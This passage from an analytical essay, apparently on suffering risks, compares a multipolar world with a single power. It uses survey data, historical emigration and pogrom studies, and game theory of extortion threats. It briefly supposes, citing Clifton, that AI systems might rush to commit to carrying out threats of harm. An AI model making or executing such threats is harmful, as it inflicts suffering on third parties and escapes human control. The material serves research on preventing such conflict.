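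Cruelty is also probably less correlated across countries than forms of government are. Portugal and Germany both had authoritarian governments in 1940. António Salazar's dictatorship in Portugal borrowed from Italian fascism, and its secret police tortured prisoners, but it did nothing comparable to the Holocaust.

### How many people want eternal punishment

If people in different countries had very different attitudes to punishment, that would be some reason to expect their governments to behave differently. The most direct evidence on this is the survey on eternal punishment in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, conducted online with 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The analysis includes only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, gave a plausible age, said they had answered honestly and did not badly contradict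 themselves when asked what shares of humanity deserve great happiness and unbearable pain.

In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11 to 14% of these respondents consistently wanted people to create a hell if none exists, compared with 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. In two other versions of the question, respondents were asked whether the world should have a system that "makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and whether they would create one themselves. Between 7 and 11% consistently endorsed these in the first three countries, and between 16 and 24% in the other three.

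The paper warns against taking the answers at face value. Some respondents may have rushed through a strange and abstract question to earn more per hour, and some may have wanted only to express disapproval of evil. Translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. The samples were also unrepresentative. In one American sample, 39% of respondents were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in another that was closer to the national figure. But a stricter selection of 748 respondents gave similar, slightly less punitive results.

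The differences between countries are especially doubtful. The British and American respondents were recruited through one company and most of the others through another. In Pakistan, only 13% of the people surveyed met the criteria for inclusion. Of those included, 51% agreed that people should create hell, but just 10.5% also said, in answer to separate questions, that the pain should last forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. Pakistan's place in the lower group may therefore reflect careless answers more than mild attitudes. When the question about creating hell is taken by itself, agreement was 18–20% in the British and American samples and 51–57% in the other four.

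Taken at face value, the consistent answers vary much more within countries than between them. By a rough calculation, country of residence accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who wants hell. A minority wants it in the United Kingdom and China, which are mostly non-religious, and in Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which are mostly Muslim. On this evidence, any additional power would also have such people in its population.

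A minority of similar size in every country may give each government a similar chance of turning cruel, but it does not by itself make them turn cruel together. A movement that recruits this minority in many countries at once might. Christianity and Islam have about 4.4 billion followers between them, spread across many rival states, and the idea of hell is central to both. In Buddhism and Hinduism, by contrast, hell is temporary. No serious theologian seems to have proposed that people should build a hell, and most believers would think it blasphemous to take over a judgement that belongs to God. The movement would have to overcome that objection in every country where it spread.

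### Whether competition makes powers alike

Competition can make powers similar even if none of them wants to be like the others. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

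Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, fears that competition could eventually remove most of what makes life worthwhile. He imagines human minds, copied into computers, buying more and more of their mental abilities from specialised suppliers until nobody conscious remains. In another scenario, workers remain conscious but do only drudgery, because those who spend time on music or friendship fall behind. A country acting alone could try to protect such pleasures, but it would lose ground to rivals that did not, and might give up once it foresaw this. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control the process.

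This is an argument for a single power, but it has little to do with deliberate suffering. An unconscious economy contains no suffering, and drudgery that arises as a by-product of competition isn't inflicted on purpose. Competition might even work against cruelty for its own sake, because torturing people uses up resources. Suppose a cruel power and a decent one start out equal in size, but running prisons lowers the cruel power's annual growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point. After 1,000 years it would be about 37% as large as its rival, and after 5,000 years less than 1%.

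Selection would, however, favour useful cruelty, such as a power using terror to get more work out of its subjects, if terror really was effective. Assadi suggests that digital workers in a competitive economy might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Competition would select for whichever made them more productive, whether or not they suffered. It might therefore make rival powers less sadistic but more indifferent to suffering.

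These pressures seem weak at present. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive. He suggests that people today are rich enough to afford such choices, and that technology changes too fast for any one set of institutions to drive out the rest. Both conditions may end if growth reaches its physical limits and population catches up. People may then live close to subsistence again, and practices that give even a slight advantage would have time to spread everywhere.

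According to Assadi, three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. Any one of them might be enough. He argues that if nothing else could prevent it, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as the absence of all three. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 70% chance of no strong cooperation if there is no world government, and a 50% chance of no such technology if both are absent. They should then give an evolutionary future at least a 21% chance (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5).

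A strong defence would let powers remain different from one another. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. But a strong defence would also protect cruel powers. Assadi notes that a group could compete hard until it was safe from attack and only then act on its real values. A fanatical government could do this too, concentrating on growth while rivals threatened it and building torture chambers afterwards.

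### Whether cruelty and intolerance are handicaps

If ruthless powers usually defeat scrupulous ones, competition will make the survivors more alike and worse. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives several reasons to fear this. Fanatics will use methods that others reject, as Iran did when it sent child soldiers into human-wave attacks. They also tend to put more of their resources into weapons. On average, full democracies spend about 40% less on their armed forces than authoritarian states, and North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its output on its army and nuclear programme.

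But being willing to do anything gives a regime an advantage only if its extreme methods work. The Nazis and imperial Japan gained no large advantage from their medical experiments, which were certain to torture and kill the subjects. The paper raises the concern that this could change if a regime found it profitable to exploit digital minds in ways that made them suffer.

Intolerance also seriously weakens fanatical regimes. The Nazis drove out Jewish scientists, some of whom then worked for Germany's enemies, and the Nazi nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics". Certainty leads to bad strategy. ISIS wasted fighters on the unimportant Syrian town of Dabiq because a prophecy said that the final battle would happen there. Fanatics also find it hard to keep allies, since communists, religious fundamentalists and nationalists of different countries usually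 regard one another as enemies. Liberal democracies can cooperate more easily, and they produce about 75% of the world's output.

Some fanatical regimes have avoided part of this disadvantage by letting experts think freely about weapons but not about other subjects, or by stealing technology from more open societies. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and remained a superpower for decades despite its inefficient economy. Even when intolerance leads to defeat, this can take a long time. The Nazis lost their war within six years, but by then they had murdered six million Jews and millions of other people.

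On balance, the historical record suggests that fanaticism is a handicap in the long run, which would make pN, the chance that one of many powers is cruel, fall over time. But Caplan's argument about stagnation implies that most of this handicap depends on having freer rivals. For example, exiled scientists can strengthen a freer country only if one exists. In the earlier example of twenty countries that each have a 90% chance of being totalitarian, the chance that none is free would rise from 12% if their outcomes were independent to 28% if they had a correlation of 0.2.

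## Can the persecuted leave?

If even one decent country exists, some of a cruel ruler's victims may be able to move there. Bostrom counts emigration among the correctives that a singleton would lack, and victims can use it without waiting for a foreign army or a kinder successor. But it works only if the ruler lets people go, another power admits them, they recognise the danger in time, and they can afford the move.

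If each of the four conditions held for 70% of victims, independently of the others, only 24% could leave. The real share may be lower, because the conditions tend to hold at different times. Borders are easiest to cross before most people see a reason to leave, and by the time the danger is obvious, many other refugees are applying for the same visas.

### How exit could restrain a ruler

The economist Albert Hirschman gave this subject much of its vocabulary. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that people can respond to a failing firm, organisation or state by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. He applied the idea to governments in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978).

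When victims leave, they escape the ruler's reach, and the ruler loses their taxes and skills. A ruler who foresees that loss may decide not to persecute anyone. Hirschman's simplest example is the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whose families left a chief who demanded too much and joined a better-run band. They could do this because there was plenty of unoccupied land. But Hirschman notes that unoccupied land can also encourage slavery, since landlords whose workers could easily leave have a reason to hold them by force.

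Several eighteenth-century writers hoped that European governments would rule better if people and money could leave. Montesquieu thought rulers had to govern more wisely once merchants could move their wealth abroad by bill of exchange, a written order to pay. The French statesman Turgot wrote in 1778 that asylum in America would force European governments to be just. Hirschman is less hopeful, because the rich can leave much more easily than the poor. Bankers who threaten to move their money may protect themselves without helping peasants.

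Many scholars have since argued that Europe's division into rival states restrained its governments and protected dissenters. John Locke took refuge in the Dutch Republic, and Voltaire settled near the Swiss border. The Huguenots, France's Protestants, are a better test because they were so numerous. In 1685 Louis XIV outlawed their worship and forbade ordinary believers to emigrate. About 200,000 of perhaps 800,000 fled anyway, and Prussia, England and the Dutch Republic welcomed them. Leaving therefore helped roughly a quarter of the Huguenots, but the prospect of losing skilled craftsmen and merchants did not deter the king from persecuting them.

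A simple inequality shows when it should. Suppose persecution gains the ruler g per victim, in confiscated property or popularity. A share e of the victims leave, and each departure costs the ruler v in future taxes and services. Persecution pays if

g > e × v

If v is 10 and a quarter of the victims would leave, persecution has to gain the ruler more than 2.5 per victim to be worthwhile. This protects people the ruler finds useful. If the ruler wants them gone, v is negative and each departure gives the ruler another reason to persecute. A sadist who wants to keep victims loses something when they leave, but can prevent this by locking the border.

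### Closed borders

Hirschman compares Ireland and East Germany, which both lost many people in the 1950s, to show that states can respond to mass emigration in opposite ways. Irish emigration reached 15 per thousand residents a year between 1956 and 1961, and public alarm helped produce a 1958 economic plan meant to give people reasons to stay. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, or roughly 12 per thousand a year, and its government built the Berlin Wall. East German border guards later killed many people who tried to cross.

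North Korea has closed its borders more thoroughly. About 34,000 of its people have reached South Korea since the 1990s, just over one in a thousand of its present population. Arrivals fell from nearly 3,000 in 2009 to fewer than 100 in 2021, after the government sealed the border during the pandemic. China sends back many of the North Koreans it catches, and North Korea may punish the families of people who escape.

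The worst governments have the most to fear from open borders, so leaving is likely to be hardest where people most need to. A government can also close its border selectively, letting critics go while keeping doctors and engineers. It then loses few of the people it values, so the prospect of emigration does little to deter persecution.

### Leaving Nazi Germany

Nazi Germany allowed Jews to leave until late 1941 and for most of that time wanted them to. Even so, more than two-thirds of the Jewish community was still there at the end of 1938. In *The Refugee's Dilemma*, Buggle, Mayer and colleagues (2023) investigated why so many stayed, using a list of Jewish residents that the German Federal Archives compiled from more than 1,000 sources. The list records when people emigrated and where they went, or when the Nazis deported them.

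People were more likely to leave if others they knew had left or been detained by the Nazis. To measure this, Buggle and colleagues assumed that people born in the same town within five years of each other probably knew one another. They looked at acquaintances who had since moved to other German cities, so that the same local events would not affect both people. They used these patterns to model whether people left and which country they chose, and then simulated different policies from 1936 onwards. The ranges below come from two ways of estimating the model.

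| Change from 1936 | Extra emigrants | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| United States admits 5,000 more people that year | 8.5–13.6% | 5.1–7.8% |
| Palestine stays as open as in 1935 | 7.3–10.5% | 4.4–6.1% |
| All destinations let refugees work freely | 12.2–20.3% | 5.9–10.2% |
| Fares to all overseas ports are halved | 9.7–13.8% | 5.7–8.0% |
| Jews expect detentions on the scale that followed the 1938 pogroms | 2.6–4.3% | 1.3–2.2% |

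Admission was clearly a serious obstacle, though no single change would have saved most of the victims. The United States' quota for Germany and Austria was 27,370 people a year. It went unfilled in the early 1930s, but after the pogroms of November 1938 more than 300,000 people were waiting for visas, enough to fill the quota for about eleven years.

In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss the refugees. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, delegates expressed sympathy, but most offered excuses for not admitting more people. Only the Dominican Republic agreed to take additional refugees. The USC Shoah Foundation's *80 years ago* (2018) calls the conference "a display of self-interest".

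The Great Depression had made jobs scarce nearly everywhere, and hostility to Jews was widespread, so governments tended to refuse refugees together. The 32 possible refuges were therefore not 32 independent chances of safety. When countries refuse for shared reasons like these, victims can be trapped even if none of those countries is cruel. A country that opens its border alone also attracts some people who would otherwise have escaped to another country, so the increase in its arrivals overstates the number of people it saves.

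Some refuges didn't stay safe. The Nazis later deported about 11% of all emigrants, but 54% of those who had gone to the Netherlands and 36% of those who had gone to Belgium. In the lower set of estimates, free access to work would have led 7,672 more people to emigrate but saved only 5,865 lives, because many would have moved to countries that Germany later occupied.

Being warned of the danger seems to have mattered less than being admitted to another country. Many Jews at first expected Hitler's government not to last, and the Nazis had detained fewer than 1% of them before 1938. But the simulation assumes only that people foresaw the detentions, not the genocide, which Buggle and colleagues thought nobody could realistically have predicted in 1936. People who had known about the genocide would surely have tried much harder to leave, so the simulation does not show that better warning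 would have helped little.

Leaving was also expensive. Ocean fares ranged from about 10% to 100% of an average German's yearly income. Wealthier emigrants paid a 25% flight tax, and the government let them take only a small part of their savings abroad. By one estimate, emigrants between 1933 and 1937 paid an effective tax of 77%. The Nazis therefore profited from departures that might have cost another government money. The study has no data on individual wealth, so it cannot show how many people stayed because they were poor.

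### How much of the killing emigration prevented

The simulations cover 167,108 adults, of whom 62,969 emigrated and 104,139 were still in Germany when deportation began. About 10% of deportees survived. If nobody had emigrated, roughly 150,000 of these adults would have died. An estimated 99,434 did, so emigration prevented about a third of the deaths.

The same result follows from a formula. If a share e of victims leave and a share d of those who leave fall into the persecutor's hands again, exit averts

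e × (1 − d)

of the harm. Here e is about 0.38 and d about 0.10, which gives 0.34. The sample includes only people whose emigration or deportation date is known, and historians generally think that more than half of Germany's Jews got out. If 60% left and the Nazis later caught a tenth of them, exit averted 54%.

Even the lower figure is much too high for the Holocaust as a whole. German Jews had more than eight years to leave, but most of the six million Jews whom the Nazis murdered lived in countries that Germany invaded, and many had only days or weeks. If 300,000 Jews from Germany and Austria got away for good, they would be about 5% of all those who were murdered or escaped. Including perhaps a million more who fled east into the Soviet interior ahead of the German army raises the share to about 18%. Stalin's Soviet Union was also a murderous dictatorship, so a country does not have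 to be free to save lives as a refuge.

These figures count only deaths. Many emigrants had suffered beatings and robbery before they left, and exile did not undo that.

### Persecution where authority is divided

Fragmentation can also make persecution worse. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, rumours spread that Jews had poisoned wells, and mobs and town councils attacked them across the Holy Roman Empire. The empire was divided into principalities, bishoprics and self-governing cities, and the emperor's authority over them varied greatly.

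In *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, Finley and Koyama (2016) studied 340 Jewish communities there, all but 37 of which suffered some persecution. They scored what happened to each from 1 to 5: 1 if the community was spared, 2 if the authorities expelled it, 3 if a few people died, 4 if attackers killed many, and 5 if they wiped it out. Scores were about 0.8 points higher in self-governing cities than in places under the emperor or a secular prince, and between 1.1 and 1.2 points higher in the seats of bishops and archbishops. These comparisons allow for trade, geography, earlier pogroms and the spread of the plague.

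Finley and Koyama's explanation is that rulers competed to tax the same communities. Church law forbade Christians to lend at interest, so Jewish moneylenders earned profits that rulers could tax, and a ruler who expected this income had a reason to protect them. In their model, if a sole ruler could collect 25 units from a community, two rulers taxing the same community would get about 11 each, and three about 6 each. Rulers who shared a community would therefore have little reason to pay for guards or confront a mob.

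The emperor Charles IV protected the Jews of Prague, where his authority was strong. In Nuremberg he gave the city council a letter excusing it in advance for any harm to the Jews there, and the townspeople later burned or slaughtered the whole community.

Bishops' seats and free cities may have differed from other places in ways the study could not measure, and it has no direct figures for what each ruler earned. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that having more rulers always makes people safer. It is weaker evidence against dividing the world into separate territories, because the major secular princes were also largely independent, and Jews under them tended to fare better. The danger seems to come from several authorities claiming the same people, with each able to harm them and none fully responsible for them. Fragmentation also gave some Jews a refuge in neighbouring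 Poland, where King Casimir protected them.

*Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, 2017) found a related pattern over a much longer period by comparing 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800 with estimates of past temperatures. Five years of growing seasons that averaged about a third of a degree colder than usual raised the chance of persecution in the next five years from about 2% to between 3% and 3.5%. The effect was strongest where the soil was poor or the state was weak. In 1320, after years of failed harvests, bands of peasants attacked Jews in France. The king protected Jews where he could, but massacres took place wherever royal authority was weak.

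So victims may need a border they can cross and a ruler strong enough to protect them. Several secure, well-run states could provide both. A world of collapsing states might have more borders but be more dangerous. However, a strong state can also persecute people more effectively, as Nazi Germany did, and the medieval evidence mostly concerns rulers who wanted to keep their Jewish subjects.

Rulers who valued a minority less could at least expel it. In an article for the economics website VoxEU, Anderson and colleagues described an earlier version of their data, with 785 expulsions and 614 violent persecutions that stopped short of full expulsion. Expulsion was cruel, and many people must have died on the road, but rulers could expel them only because they had somewhere else to go. A world government that wanted to get rid of a minority could not send it abroad.

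*Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) offers some evidence that a minority's usefulness can protect it. Cities where the Black Death killed a larger share of people were less likely to persecute Jews. One possible reason is that the surviving townspeople had already lost many of the people whose work they relied on and could not do without more of them. In the inequality above, this would mean that v had risen. This protection disappears if a ruler can replace the victims' work with machines.

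### The people who stay behind

Departures can also hurt the people who remain. In his 1970 book, excerpted as Hirschman (1994), Hirschman writes that voice, or protest from within, can be "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members leave. He had left Germany himself in 1933 as a young man, and Heins (2020) quotes his later recollection that most young Jews emigrated as he did and left behind a severely weakened community.

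Hirschman thought it obvious that an authoritarian regime grows stronger in the short run when dissenters leave, and many such regimes deport their critics for this reason. Until 1961, East Germans who might have organised an opposition at home could leave for the West. Hirschman also cites a study of Italy before the First World War, which found that socialists won fewer votes where more people had emigrated.

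Emigration may affect a place's politics for generations. More than a million Germans emigrated to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. *Exit and Voice*, a study of German politics from 1848 to 1933, found that places with higher emigration in those years later voted more heavily for the Nazis. Emigration one standard deviation higher was associated with a Nazi vote 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. This might be because liberals left, or because some lasting feature of those places both drove liberals out and later made the Nazis popular.

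A small calculation shows how much this could matter. If a share e of victims escape but the regime then treats the rest worse by a fraction h, exit averts only

1 − (1 − e) × (1 + h)

of the harm. If a fifth leave and the regime becomes a quarter harsher, exit averts nothing. If it becomes half as harsh again, total suffering rises by 20%.

Emigration can also make a government milder, in which case h would be negative. Hirschman suggests that nineteenth-century European governments could safely give more people the vote partly because so many anarchists and socialists had left for America. In East Germany, however, the relief did not last. Several years after the government allowed a wave of emigration, political offences rose in the counties that had lost the most people, mainly because more residents tried to cross the border illegally.

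In 1989, emigration and protest together brought down the East German regime. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, observes that people had previously experienced the two mainly as alternatives. As large numbers fled to West Germany, demonstrations grew in the major cities. Some marchers chanted that they wanted to leave, and others that they were staying. The threat of losing its population may have weakened the government just when it faced crowds it was reluctant to shoot.

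Having nowhere to go might even encourage people to protest. Hirschman makes this point about wealthy people in the largest capitalist countries, who put more effort into influencing politics because they have no better place to move their money. Everyone under a world government would also have nowhere to go. But wealthy people in a capitalist country can lobby without much fear of prison. If a regime tortures everyone who complains, people who can't leave are more likely to stay silent than to protest.

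### Victims born in captivity

Unlike the people discussed so far, many victims never have any freedom to leave. In the United States before the Civil War, most slaves were born into slavery, and their owners controlled where they went. The 1850 census counted about 1,000 who had escaped in the previous year, out of 3.2 million (roughly 0.03%). Having free states and Canada nearby helped some escape but did little for the great majority.

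Digital minds would be in a worse position, if such minds can exist and suffer. A mind running on a ruler's computers could not walk to a border. It might not know that other powers existed, because the ruler could control everything it perceived. If someone smuggled out a copy, the original would still be captive. Children on a remote planet would be nearly as helpless if the government owned all the ships.

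A ruler who can easily create victims can also replace any who escape. If a thousand escaped from a ruler who wanted to torment a million minds, the ruler could make another thousand. Those who escaped would be much better off, but the total amount of suffering would hardly change. Fear of losing taxes would not deter such a ruler, who would have created the victims only to make them suffer.

Outsiders might still free captives by force or buy their release, but captives would then depend on outsiders rather than on their own ability to leave. Being unable to leave matters most for s-risks, whose victims would probably be digital minds or live in space settlements far from any refuge.

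### What emigration adds to r

The cases above are not a good measure of deterrence, because historians record the persecutions that took place, not those that rulers decided against for fear of losing subjects. If rulers decided against many, being able to leave prevents more harm than the number of refugees suggests.

With that reservation, the evidence supports an r between 0 and about 0.5 for exit alone. The top of that range depends on the more generous estimate for German Jews, who had years to leave a country whose government mostly wanted them gone. For human victims in general, 0.05 to 0.2 seems more plausible, because many cruel governments close their borders or attack people who have no time to flee. For victims created in captivity, r is close to 0. If 99% of future victims were captive digital minds and exit averted 20% of the harm to the rest, the overall r would be 0.002.

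The example in the break-even comparison used an r of 0.4 for escape, intervention and early overthrow together. If r were only 0.1 and the chance of cruelty were 5% under either arrangement, expected suffering before counting threats would be 4.5% of the maximum in a divided world and 5% under a single power. Threats between rivals would then have to add only half a percentage point to make the two equally bad.

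## Would rival powers threaten to create suffering?

In a world of many powers, one might threaten to create suffering because another would give up a great deal to prevent it. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, counts such threats among the important forms of agential s-risk. The threatening power may want only a concession, and those it threatens to harm could be people or minds with no part in the dispute.

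When a threat succeeds, the target gives something up, but nobody suffers the threatened harm. The term t in the break-even comparison therefore depends on how often powers make threats, how often the targets refuse, and how often the threateners then follow through.

### When a threat pays

Suppose the threatener demands something worth d, and the target concedes with probability a. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat with probability q, at a cost to itself of c. Making the threat pays on average if

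a·d > (1 − a)·q·c

Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the target concedes (d = 10), loses 20 if it carries out the threat (c = 20), and always follows through if the target refuses (q = 1). If the target has a 90% chance of conceding, the expected gain is 9 and the expected loss is 2, so the threat is worth making. At 50%, the expected gain is 5 and the expected loss is 10, so it isn't. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of conceding is two-thirds.

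A threatener who judges these odds correctly will make the threat only if the target concedes at least two-thirds of the time, so at most a third of such threats would be carried out. That limit depends heavily on c, the amount the threatener loses by following through. If c were 1 instead of 20, the threat would be worth making whenever the chance of concession was above 9%, and up to 91% of threats could be carried out. A sadist would enjoy carrying out the threat, which makes c negative, and so would gain whether or not the target conceded.

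The victims' suffering does not appear in the inequality because the threatener gives it no weight. It matters only because it affects the target's decision. If the target minds the threatened harm as much as losing h, and ignores the effect on later disputes, it does better by conceding when q·h is greater than d. If h is 100 and d is 10, the target does better by conceding when the chance that the threatener will follow through is more than 10%. A terrible enough threat can therefore work even if the target thinks it is probably a bluff.

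### Making a threat believable

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between powerful AI systems, Clifton (2020) explains why a one-off threat should fail between perfectly rational parties. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off and can't change the target's answer. A target who knows this will refuse, and a threatener who foresees the refusal won't make the threat.

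People do not always behave like this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Players often reject unfair offers, even though they only lose money by doing so. Clifton points out that this has the same structure as carrying out a threat, and that AI systems could pick up similar habits from humans or from being trained against one another.

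A threatener can also try to remove its own freedom to back down. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists this as one of four techniques. The threatener can also stake something it will forfeit if it relents, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational or, like Hitler, actually be irrational.

Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* reprints a passage on this problem from Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*. Schelling suggests, very tentatively, that a nation's threat to defend its homeland is credible even if nobody states it, while a threat to fight over anything abroad usually has to be made credible. A threat to torment third parties would also have to be made credible, unless the threatener already had a reputation for cruelty. Schelling (1980) also wrote about threats that leave something to chance, in which a state does things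 that might lead to war without promising to start one. Such a threat has a low q, but it may still work if the harm is great enough.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä suggests that promises may be easier to make credible than extortion, because proving one's intentions often takes some effort from the other side. Both parties to a trade want to check that the deal is sound, but the target of a threat would rather not hear the proof. A kidnapper would struggle to hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract obliging him to kill his hostages.

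Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, because outsiders can understand how they work without any cooperation. These devices are better suited to destruction than to complicated agreements. The Soviet Union presumably built a nuclear control system that sensor readings alone could trigger, but it lost much of the deterrent effect by telling outsiders so little about the system.

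### How rational parties end up carrying out threats

If each side knew exactly what the other would do, neither would have a reason to let a threat be carried out. The target would concede in advance, or the threatener would not make the threat. In practice, each side has to guess how determined the other is, and each gains by seeming more determined than it is.

Suppose a threatener puts the chance of concession at 90% when it is really 50%. It makes the threat expecting to gain 7 on average, but the average result is a loss of 5, and it carries out half of such threats. Powers that underestimate their targets' resolve are also more likely to make threats, so a disproportionate share of the threats that occur will be mistakes.

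Another danger is that both sides commit to threats too early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each wants to do it first. If both do it at once, they crash. Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people directing them, might similarly rush to commit to carrying out threats before their rivals do. Close monitoring might reveal such a commitment in time to stop it. But it would also make commitments more tempting, because a commitment can only make a rival back down if the rival knows about it.

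*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which each side gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare and crash. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. In one equilibrium, each side dares with a probability of one in six, and neither could do better by changing its odds. They crash in one of every 36 games on average. Rival powers with 25 independent disputes like this would have about a 50% chance of at least one crash, even if no one made a mistake.

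Clifton suggests a more careful commitment: each side could threaten to act only if the other refuses a particular split, rather than whenever it doesn't get everything it wants. This works if both have the same split in mind. If they have different ideas of fairness, each may be committed to punishing the other for an offer that the other considered generous.

Reputation can make it rational to carry out a threat even after it has failed. Suppose a threatener would lose 20 by following through, but would raise the chance of concession from 50% to 80% in ten later disputes worth 10 each. The expected gain is 30, so the threatener follows through. The target may reason similarly and refuse a small demand because giving in would invite ten more. Both could then be acting sensibly given the disputes they expect later, while the hostages suffer over something of little value to either.

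### Why fanatics make worse extortionists

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that fanatics' threats are more credible than their promises. If a fanatic threatens to kill someone for heresy, the threat is believable because fanatics have often killed heretics. But a fanatic's promise to protect someone is hard to trust if the fanatic thinks that person is evil and deserves punishment. Hitler, for example, invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 despite his non-aggression pact with Stalin.

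This matters because extortion requires a promise as well as a threat: the target has to believe that giving in will prevent the harm. Let b be the probability that the threatener spares the hostages if the target pays. Conceding costs the target d, plus an expected (1 − b)·h in case the threatener breaks its word. Refusing costs q·h. The target therefore does better to concede only if

d < (q + b − 1)·h

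Suppose h is 100. An ordinary extortionist who follows through half the time and keeps 90% of its promises can get up to 40. A fanatic who follows through 90% of the time but keeps only 20% of its promises can get at most 10. If both demand 20, a rational target pays the ordinary extortionist and refuses the fanatic, who then probably carries out the threat. Fanatics may therefore gain less from extortion than others but cause more suffering through it.

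They are also harder to threaten in return. The same study cites interviews with failed suicide bombers suggesting that many literally believe in heaven and hell, and argues that this makes them impossible to deter. A threat can also fail because the target regards the demand as sacrilege. In July 1945 the Allies warned Japan of "prompt and utter destruction" unless it surrendered. Japan's rulers arguably saw surrender as an unthinkable disgrace, and held out until the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs.

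### Hostages and nuclear weapons

Nobody has a complete record of grave threats, because many are secret and the most successful deterrent threats lead to no visible event. Clifton proposes hostage-taking and nuclear deterrence as case studies. Threats seem to be carried out at very different rates in these two cases.

Kidnappers who want money have a strong reason to keep hostages alive and release them after payment, because otherwise nobody will pay next time. Somali pirates captured thousands of seafarers between 2005 and 2012 and released the great majority. ISIS was far more willing to kill. In 2014 it murdered American and British hostages whose governments refused to pay ransoms, while it released several from continental Europe, reportedly for money. Refusing to pay may have discouraged some later kidnappings, but it did not save the hostages ISIS already held.

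Nuclear-armed states have threatened one another many times, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is only mildly reassuring, because even with a 3.6% chance of use each year, there would have been a 5% chance of getting through 81 years without it. At that rate, a nuclear attack within the next century would be almost certain. Leskelä also mentions near-launches caused by unforeseen details, such as unusual weather. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

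Vagueness may have helped. War on the Rocks, a security policy website, describes how the United States and North Korea threatened each other over North Korea's weapons programme without saying exactly what they would do. A government that has never specified its threat can back down with less embarrassment.

Neither case closely matches a threat to create suffering on a vast scale. Nuclear powers hold back largely because they expect retaliation, which makes c enormous. A power that threatened to torment minds in its own territory might face no comparable retaliation, particularly if defence were much easier than attack. It would then resemble a kidnapper whom the police cannot reach. But unlike a kidnapper, who seizes people who already exist, a power that had to create its hostages would need to persuade others that the hostages were real and could suffer.

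### What threats could cost the future

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that groups with different values could reach a good future by trading, but they see threats as a serious problem for this. In their example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he thinks are worthless. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

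They argue that even a small risk of threats being carried out could remove much of the future's expected value, especially if bad things outweigh good ones. Suppose 99% of all resources produce something good and 1% go into carrying out threats. If good and bad count equally per unit of resources, the world still has 98% of its maximum value. If bad counts 50 times as much, the value falls to 49%, and if it counts 100 times as much, the future is slightly worse than nothing. Suffering could outweigh good to this extent because it matters more morally, or because extreme suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for it.

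MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats. They could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. This loss could lead to more deliberate suffering later, though it is not deliberate suffering itself. Resources that would have been used to help victims would pass to people willing to make threats, and decent powers would be less able to take in refugees or intervene against tyrants.

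The essay does not estimate how likely such threats are to be made or carried out, and by its own account it is not based on an in-depth investigation of them. Little public research on threats exists, partly because people fear that writing about them will make them more likely. The essay's argument therefore shows how much it would matter if threats were carried out on a given scale, but gives little indication of what scale to expect. Its practical conclusion is that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if doing so takes substantial resources.

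### Refusing every demand

A threatener who wanted only a concession would have no reason to threaten a target that everyone knew would never give in. A commitment never to give in works best if the target makes it publicly before receiving any threats, and if potential threateners notice and believe it.

The danger of refusing every demand is that rivals may still make threats and carry them out. Suppose a power that gives in 90% of the time would receive ten threats, and threateners always follow through when refused. One of the ten threats would then be carried out. If the power refused every demand, all remaining threats would be carried out, so the policy would reduce suffering only if it deterred more than nine threats in ten. It might well do that against calculating opponents, but it wouldn't deter a sadist or a rival that had irrevocably committed itself first. A compassionate power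 would also struggle to make such a policy believable, because the concern for victims that makes it fear the threat also gives it a reason to break its word and save them.

### Surrogate goals

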